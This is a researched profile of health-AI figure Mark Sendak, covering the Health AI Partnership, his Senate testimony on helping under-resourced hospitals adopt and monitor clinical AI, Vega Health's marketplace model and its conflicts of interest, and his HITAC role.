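Sendak traces the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) to 2018, when a mentor asked him, "how do we get AI out of the ivory tower?" At the time, only a few institutions could do what Duke did, and hardly anyone was building the infrastructure that would let poorer ones do the same. HAIP started in 2021 with support from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. By early 2024, it was working with 20 organizations across the country.

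HAIP began by collecting what leading organizations had learned. Its researchers analyzed nearly 90 interviews and identified eight key decisions an organization faces when it adopts an AI tool, according to *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a *PLOS Digital Health* paper with Sendak as last author. HAIP also runs workshops on real cases and publishes guidance on practical questions, such as how to evaluate products from outside developers. One result is Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle, a framework of procedures for checking whether a tool might worsen health inequities.

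Sendak told Guelich in 2025 that this material was not enough on its own. For that reason, HAIP had started the Practice Network in 2024. It gives direct help to five organizations. Four are federally qualified health centers (FQHCs), community clinics that receive federal funds to serve patients with little access to care. These four are in southern California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota. The fifth is a community hospital in North Carolina.

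An organization applies with a use for AI that it has already made a priority. HAIP meets several times a month with each organization it accepts and helps it evaluate products, negotiate with vendors and design a pilot. Experts from more experienced organizations also hold office hours. Two of the five sites chose AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. Another two chose AI products from their EHR vendors, and one chose an FDA-approved medical device.

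The clinic also needs its own team, with a project manager, IT and analytics staff, a clinician who champions the tool and a senior executive who commits the budget. DIHI runs projects at Duke in much the same way, but a community clinic may not have an analytics team. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that outside firms or hubs could fill such gaps.

In written answers to senators, Sendak described how an organization should test a tool. It first runs the tool on its own historical data. Then it holds a "silent trial," in which the tool runs on current patients' data but nobody acts on the results. If the tool performs well enough, clinicians start using it, and the organization keeps monitoring the tool's accuracy. Duke had taken much the same steps with Sepsis Watch.

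Some organizations need help well before that stage. HAIP gave its Practice Network sites a form for vendors to fill in about their products. One FQHC replied that if a vendor answered the questions, "I don't even know what the answers mean." Any policy that relies on disclosure faces this serious problem. ONC's rule would have given the clinic more answers of the same kind, and a Model Facts label would help only if someone there understood terms such as positive predictive value.

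### Guardrails and onramps

Sendak focused on this problem in his Senate testimony on February 8, 2024, as one of five witnesses at a hearing on AI in health care. He accepted that hospitals needed guardrails, meaning good practices for using AI safely, and suggested that Medicare could make them a condition of participation. But he argued that guardrails help only organizations "already on the AI adoption highway." He said most needed an onramp first. They had burned-out clinicians and thin or negative margins, and they depended entirely on their EHR vendors for technical expertise.

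He therefore asked for public investment in three areas. Technical assistance would come through a national hub-and-spoke network, in which expert centers (hubs) help organizations with fewer resources (spokes). New infrastructure, separate from the EHR, would let a hospital test and monitor many AI products. Training would prepare clinical, technical and operational leaders to oversee AI locally. He said Congress had done something similar for EHRs when it paid for both the software and 62 regional extension centers to help organizations with few resources.

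(He also told the committee that Duke had "dramatically improved" sepsis care. His reference for this was a *Wall Street Journal* article.)

In his written answers in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Sendak did not oppose regulation. He wanted developers to publish information along the lines of HTI-1 and report adverse events, and he wanted hospitals to audit their tools periodically, disclose the high-risk ones and publish some of their performance data. This is a lot of work even for a large hospital, and he wanted payments and other market incentives to support it. He pointed out that when insurers pay for each service, a hospital can earn money from complications, so it may lose revenue by buying a tool that prevents them.

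Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, agreed at the same hearing that most organizations lacked a robust way to review AI tools. But she wanted Congress to fund a network of "assurance labs" that would develop standards and evaluate some tools for organizations that could not do it themselves.

Sendak thought central testing "does not scale." Thousands of organizations would still have to check and monitor each tool locally, he wrote, because performance depends on the patients, the software and the way staff work. He also feared that tight central control over which products could reach the market would stifle innovation. His first point is strong, and Mello herself said that some review has to happen locally. But his own plan would be harder to scale, because a lab can test a product once for everyone, while hubs have to help one organization after another. The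 two approaches could also work together, with a lab rejecting the worst products so that hospitals have fewer to test.

Much of the spending Sendak recommended would go to organizations like the ones he has worked for, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. He disclosed that DIHI had incubated four companies to sell AI products built at Duke, and the company he started in 2025 sells help with choosing and monitoring AI.

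### The hub-and-spoke proposal

Gulamali and colleagues developed the proposal in October 2025. Their hubs include experienced health systems, technology companies, insurers, universities and law firms. Each hub could specialize in a medical condition or a type of service, and a coordinating center would match hubs with spokes. For example, a community hospital that wanted a sepsis tool could get help from several hubs, including a health system that already used one. Spokes could later become hubs themselves.

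They argue that this help should come before strict rules. If the law required every organization to validate AI locally, those without the staff to do so could not use it, and the gap between rich and poor organizations would grow. This seems right, but there is a risk that regulators will wait for a capacity that nobody pays to build, while clinics keep using tools they have not checked.

The Practice Network is a very small test of the idea. The US has 6,200 hospitals and 1,500 community health centers, according to the paper, so the network's five sites are fewer than one in 1,500. If the government set up 62 centers again, as it did for EHRs, each would have about 124 organizations to serve, 25 times as many as HAIP's program. Not all of them would need help, but the centers would probably have to offer something much less intensive than several meetings a month. An independent evaluation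 of the Practice Network was under way when the paper came out, but had no results yet.

The EHR precedent is encouraging but weaker than it looks. By 2014, 89 percent of the participants in the extension center program had adopted at least part of an EHR, against 58 percent of nonparticipants. Practices that signed up for help were probably more interested in EHRs to begin with, so the difference can't all be attributed to the centers. The government was also paying providers to adopt EHRs, and no comparable payment exists for AI in general. The paper's other example, telehealth, has a similar problem. The share of doctors whose practices offered it rose from 25.1 percent in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2022, but the pandemic began and Medicare coverage broadened during those years.

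Adoption is also a poor measure of success. Sendak complained in 2017 that the EHRs hospitals bought with federal help did not let them use their data quickly. An AI tool needs monitoring for as long as it is in use, so a center that closes after helping to install it does only part of the job. Gulamali and colleagues recognize this and want programs judged by safe and effective use instead of adoption alone.

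Sendak told Guelich that in the political climate of 2025 the states would probably have to provide the money. HAIP was already working with the SCAN Foundation and the California Health Care Foundation on a program for California clinics and hospitals that serve low-income patients.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry-led group, offers a cheaper remedy. It developed a standard model card for developers to fill in, and in June 2025 Elion, a company that researches health care technology, began to show shortened versions on some of its vendor profiles. Thousands of buyers can read the same card at almost no extra cost, which is a big advantage over HAIP's approach. But a clinic can't learn from a card how a tool will perform on its own patients. The FQHC that could not understand a vendor's answers would also have trouble understanding a card, so cards are most useful to hospitals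 that already have staff who can interpret them.

### How much testing is enough

Sendak discussed evaluation most fully in a May 2025 interview with Guelich, Elion's chief executive, which the company lists among its *Buyer Resources*. He said that he would "confidently guess" that 90 percent of organizations were "flying blind" when they bought and oversaw AI. That guess may be too high for hospitals. Gulamali and colleagues cite a study in which 61 percent of hospitals evaluated most or all of their AI products locally for accuracy, and 44 percent for bias. However, a hospital can check a tool's accuracy and still oversee it badly, and the figures do not cover community clinics.

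Even organizations that test algorithms may miss important problems. At the Senate hearing, Sendak said that most discussion of bias had been about race, and that almost no studies had looked for bias against disabled people in the algorithms then in use.

Sendak wants stricter testing for some AI tools than for others. For models that predict whether a patient has a condition, he feels "very strongly" that each new site should validate the model locally and monitor it over time. He would accept much less for AI scribes. If a scribe cuts the time a doctor spends on notes after hours and the doctor is happier, he told Guelich, "that counts," even without a formal evaluation. He said he was not a purist who wanted FDA clearance and tests at several sites for every technology.

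A lighter test for scribes is reasonable only if doctors read the drafts carefully, so that they can correct mistakes before the notes enter the record. A wrong sepsis score, by contrast, can send a nurse to the wrong patient. At the Senate hearing, Mello raised the concern that doctors might not carefully check the work of AI that summarizes visits and drafts replies to patients. A doctor's satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy, since someone who rarely checks the notes may be the happiest with them. Even a small clinic could compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

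Sendak also complained that the most widely adopted AI products are often not the best, and said hospitals needed an easier way to compare tools of the same type. He added that the best choice might differ from one hospital to the next, and that he did not think any single sepsis model was best for everyone.

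## Vega Health and his current roles, 2025 to 2026

Sendak says he started Vega Health because two earlier attempts to spread hospital AI had fallen short. He described both in a June 2026 interview with Cowan and Co Ting Keh of Bessemer Venture Partners, the investment firm behind the company. The interview was a friendly one, since Co Ting Keh is also Vega's co-founder. The first attempt was to sell Sepsis Watch outside Duke, but "our first external implementation faltered." The second was the Health AI Partnership, which built a community of organizations but could not get tools working in community and rural hospitals. Sendak concluded that the barriers to spreading good AI "aren't technical." He blamed poor distribution, too little help with installation, tools that did not fit how staff work, and vendors with little incentive to help after the sale.

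Sendak said in Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth to help health systems* that only two health systems were using Sepsis Watch after ten years of work and a multimillion-dollar federal grant to commercialize it. A company that supplies a hospital's EHR can switch on a new AI tool for its customers, but an inventor at a university has no comparable way to distribute one.

The Ohio test of Sepsis Watch partly supports him, because the model ranked patients well at hospitals that hadn't helped build it. However, most of its alarms there would have been false, which is a technical problem as well as a workflow problem. Preparing each hospital's data is also technical, and it took up much of the work on Duke's kidney tool. So Sendak may be right that the algorithm is rarely the obstacle, but much of what Vega sells is technical work. He has not named the site where Sepsis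 Watch faltered, and nobody appears to have published an account of what went wrong, so outsiders can't check his explanation.

His judgment of the partnership is also hard to check. He told Fierce Healthcare that a nonprofit based at a university could not do the "last mile," meaning finding tools, installing them and analyzing the results. Universities do usually leave that work to companies, but the partnership's program of direct help was small, and its evaluation was unfinished when Vega launched. The program may have needed more money, and Sendak now sells the alternative. Vega does fit his hub-and-spoke plan, which allowed technology companies to be hubs.

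### What Vega sells

Vega Health launched publicly on October 16, 2025, with $4 million in seed funding from Bessemer. In its launch release, the company advertised more than ten AI tools from Duke. Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* puts the number at around a dozen, including Sepsis Watch. Sendak told Axios that the funding would last about two years.

Axios counted seven full-time employees at Vega Health at the end of October 2025. A few days later, GrepBeat's *Durham's Vega Health Connects Healthcare Systems and AI Developers* (2025) reported a team of five, and CAP Today's *Company increases access to AI innovations developed by health care professionals* (2026) reported a team of ten in February 2026.

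A hospital pays Vega an annual subscription. Vega installs its platform inside the hospital's computer systems, connects it to the EHR and runs tools from its marketplace on the hospital's data, so the hospital can compare them before buying. It then helps staff fit the chosen tool into their work. After that, it monitors the tool's accuracy, whether clinicians use it, what happens to patients and whether the hospital gets its money back. This is close to the routine Sendak recommended to senators in 2024, except that Vega does most of the work. If nothing in the marketplace is suitable, Vega offers to build a new tool with the hospital and sell it to others later.

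The hospital pays separately for each tool, and Vega splits that money with the developer. The licenses are non-exclusive, so developers can also sell their tools elsewhere. Developers get the results of each local test for free, which is useful because they rarely find out how their tools perform at other hospitals. Vega does not appear to have published its prices or its share of the revenue.

A second tool should cost a hospital less to install than the first, because the platform is already connected to the hospital's data. Sendak found this kind of saving missing in 2017. But Vega, with a handful of people, still has to sort out each new customer's data.

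Sendak says Vega is for the 93 percent of American hospitals that nobody takes seriously as innovators, while most health AI companies compete for the same 400 hospitals affiliated with elite universities. He told Bessemer that events had confirmed his faith in the community hospital market sooner than he expected, but gave no sales figures. That same month, Vega was live with only two community health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation*. Both included critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

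Sendak said Vega's first two customers had already had trouble with AI. One had worked with a billing technology vendor that largely disappeared after the sale. At the other, clinicians and IT staff had spent years trying to get a decision support tool to work.

In June 2026, Vega also licensed five models from the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation (PCCI), a nonprofit that began as part of a large public hospital system in Dallas. Duke and PCCI were then Vega's only suppliers. PCCI's president, Steve Miff, told Fierce Healthcare that his organization had a small marketing team and no sales team, which supports Sendak's argument about distribution.

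The performance figures in Vega Health's announcement of the deal come from PCCI itself. PCCI's model for hospital inpatients raised sepsis alarms an average of 19 hours before doctors typically gave antibiotics, compared with 1.5 hours for "current industry models." The announcement does not give the share of false alarms, and the lead time means little without it, because a model that flagged every patient on arrival would give even more warning. PCCI also credits another model with preventing more than 2,000 harmful drug events and saving over $17 million, or roughly $8,500 per event, but the announcement does not explain how PCCI estimated what would have happened without the model.

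Vega has named one customer, Baptist Health, a six-hospital system based in Jacksonville, Florida. It is unclear whether Baptist is one of the two systems that were live in June. In February 2026, Baptist began offering some patients hospital-level care at home, and Vega later announced that it had built a tool to help find them. A large language model searches every inpatient's chart, compares it with Baptist's criteria and suggests good candidates, whom clinical staff then evaluate. Vega and Baptist also plan a tool that brings up a patient's medication history when they are admitted from the emergency department, and another that predicts health problems.

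Staff will soon notice if the home care tool suggests unsuitable patients, but they won't see the suitable ones it misses unless someone at Baptist reads a sample of charts for patients it did not suggest. Vega describes the arrangement as "milestone-driven" and focused on results, but does not give the milestones or say whether its pay depends on them. By early December 2026, Vega did not appear to have published patient outcomes from any customer or announced further funding.

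Vega built this first tool specifically for Baptist. A good result would show that Vega can work well with a hospital, but it would be little evidence that the marketplace can make tools from one hospital work in another.

### Selling tools and monitoring them

Vega promised "unbiased monitoring" in its launch release. But it gets part of the price when a hospital buys a tool, so it can lose money if its monitoring leads the hospital to drop it. At Baptist, Vega will monitor a tool it built. Sendak also spent more than a decade at the institute that developed the Duke tools, and may find it hard to be neutral about them.

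Developers pay nothing to list their tools on Vega's marketplace, and Sendak avoids promoting tools based on relationships or potential revenue, according to CAP Today. Vega tests each tool on the hospital's own patients and says it will advise against buying one that does badly. It also promises to tell the hospital if a tool later turns out not to help. The marketplace has sepsis models from both Duke and PCCI, so hospitals can compare them.

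Listing is free, so developers can't pay for a place in the marketplace, which is good. But Vega still has a larger conflict of interest, because it earns more if the hospital buys something than if it buys nothing.

The subscription is a better safeguard. Sendak told GrepBeat that Vega was building "the Costco of healthcare AI," and Costco makes much of its profit from membership fees, which gives it less reason to push any one product. In an invented example, a hospital pays Vega $100,000 a year for the subscription and $50,000 for each of four tools, and Vega keeps 30 percent of the price of the tools. Vega earns $160,000 a year from that hospital. It loses $15,000 if it advises the hospital to drop a bad tool, but it loses all $160,000 if the hospital catches it hiding bad results and leaves.

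Vega's customers are mostly hospitals that lack the staff to check how well a tool works, so a mediocre one could stay in use for years without anyone there noticing. This weakens Vega's incentive to be honest, which depends on hospitals being able to detect dishonesty.

The simplest useful evidence would be a count of how often Vega has told a customer not to buy a tool or to stop using one. If Vega tested dozens of tools and never advised against any, its promise would be hard to believe. Independent researchers could also evaluate a tool at one of Vega's customers without seeing Vega's results, then compare their findings with Vega's.

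Finding out whether patients do better would be harder. Duke's experience with Sepsis Watch shows how little a before-and-after comparison can prove. Vega could introduce a tool at a customer's hospitals one at a time, in random order, and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. Most customers would be too small to give a clear answer alone, but Vega could combine results from several, since they all use its platform. Baptist's patient data never leave its cloud systems, so Vega would probably have to combine summary figures instead of patient records.

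The praise in the launch release is no substitute for any of this. It includes endorsements from Co Ting Keh and from a senior managing director at Manatt Health. Manatt was Vega's law firm in the funding round.

### His roles in December 2026

Sendak is chief executive of Vega Health, which he co-founded in 2025. He also helps lead the Health AI Partnership, which he co-founded in 2021, and has been a member of the Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC) since January 2024. ONC's profile of him also lists him as a board member of the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, but the profile is partly out of date, so that role may not be current.

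His exact position at the partnership is uncertain. In October 2025, he told Fierce Healthcare that he would stay on its leadership council. A 2026 speaker page from Hamad Medical Corporation, *Dr. Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, lists him as still co-leading the partnership. A speaker page from the same year by NCQA, a health care quality organization, mentions only that he co-founded it. The two pages don't conflict, and he most likely still helps lead the partnership, but his seat on the council is better established than the title of co-leader.

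Congress created HITAC to advise the head of ONC on health software policy, including the technical standards for exchanging patient data and the criteria that certified software must meet. HITAC had made 884 recommendations by January 2026, according to ONC's *HITAC History & Highlights*, but ONC does not have to follow them.

The committee has at least 25 members, who serve without pay. Congressional leaders appoint eight and the health secretary three, according to HHS's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Schedule of Meetings* (2026). The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, appoints the rest, including Sendak. His three-year term runs to December 2026.

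He has had less time to give advice than those dates suggest, because the Trump administration stopped the committee's meetings for about a year (Gamble, *After Year-Long Pause, HITAC Resumes Meetings to Drive Data Access Reform*, 2026). When they resumed on February 19, 2026, ONC's head, Thomas Keane, said the committee would focus on the work the law requires. Its annual report would cover only data exchange, privacy and security, and patients' access to their records. Earlier reports had included other subjects, so the change left less room for Sendak's specialty. In July he was still a member of the group drafting the report, but he missed the meeting recorded in *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Annual Report Workgroup Virtual Meeting Transcript* (2026).

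The February meeting included a short discussion of ONC's plan to drop its AI model cards, which resembled Duke's Model Facts label. Anna McCollister, a patient advocate, asked how removing them would make patients and clinicians more comfortable with AI (HITAC, 2026). Michael Lipinski of ONC repeated the agency's point about the lack of evidence and added that the rule burdened developers of certified software but not other AI companies. Hannah Galvin, who evaluates AI tools for a Boston-area health system, thought the cards were worth keeping but contained too little. She and many of her colleagues had written their own versions for vendors to fill in. Sendak joined the call late and did not speak in the discussion.

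There is no sign so far that the GAO has renewed his term. ONC's profile lists only one term, and he was not among the seven members whose reappointment ONC announced in February. His term still had most of a year to run then, so his absence from that group is weak evidence about his chances. Members can serve a second three-year term, and the GAO may not have announced its decision yet. In 2023, it announced five new members on December 20, less than two weeks before Sendak's term began.
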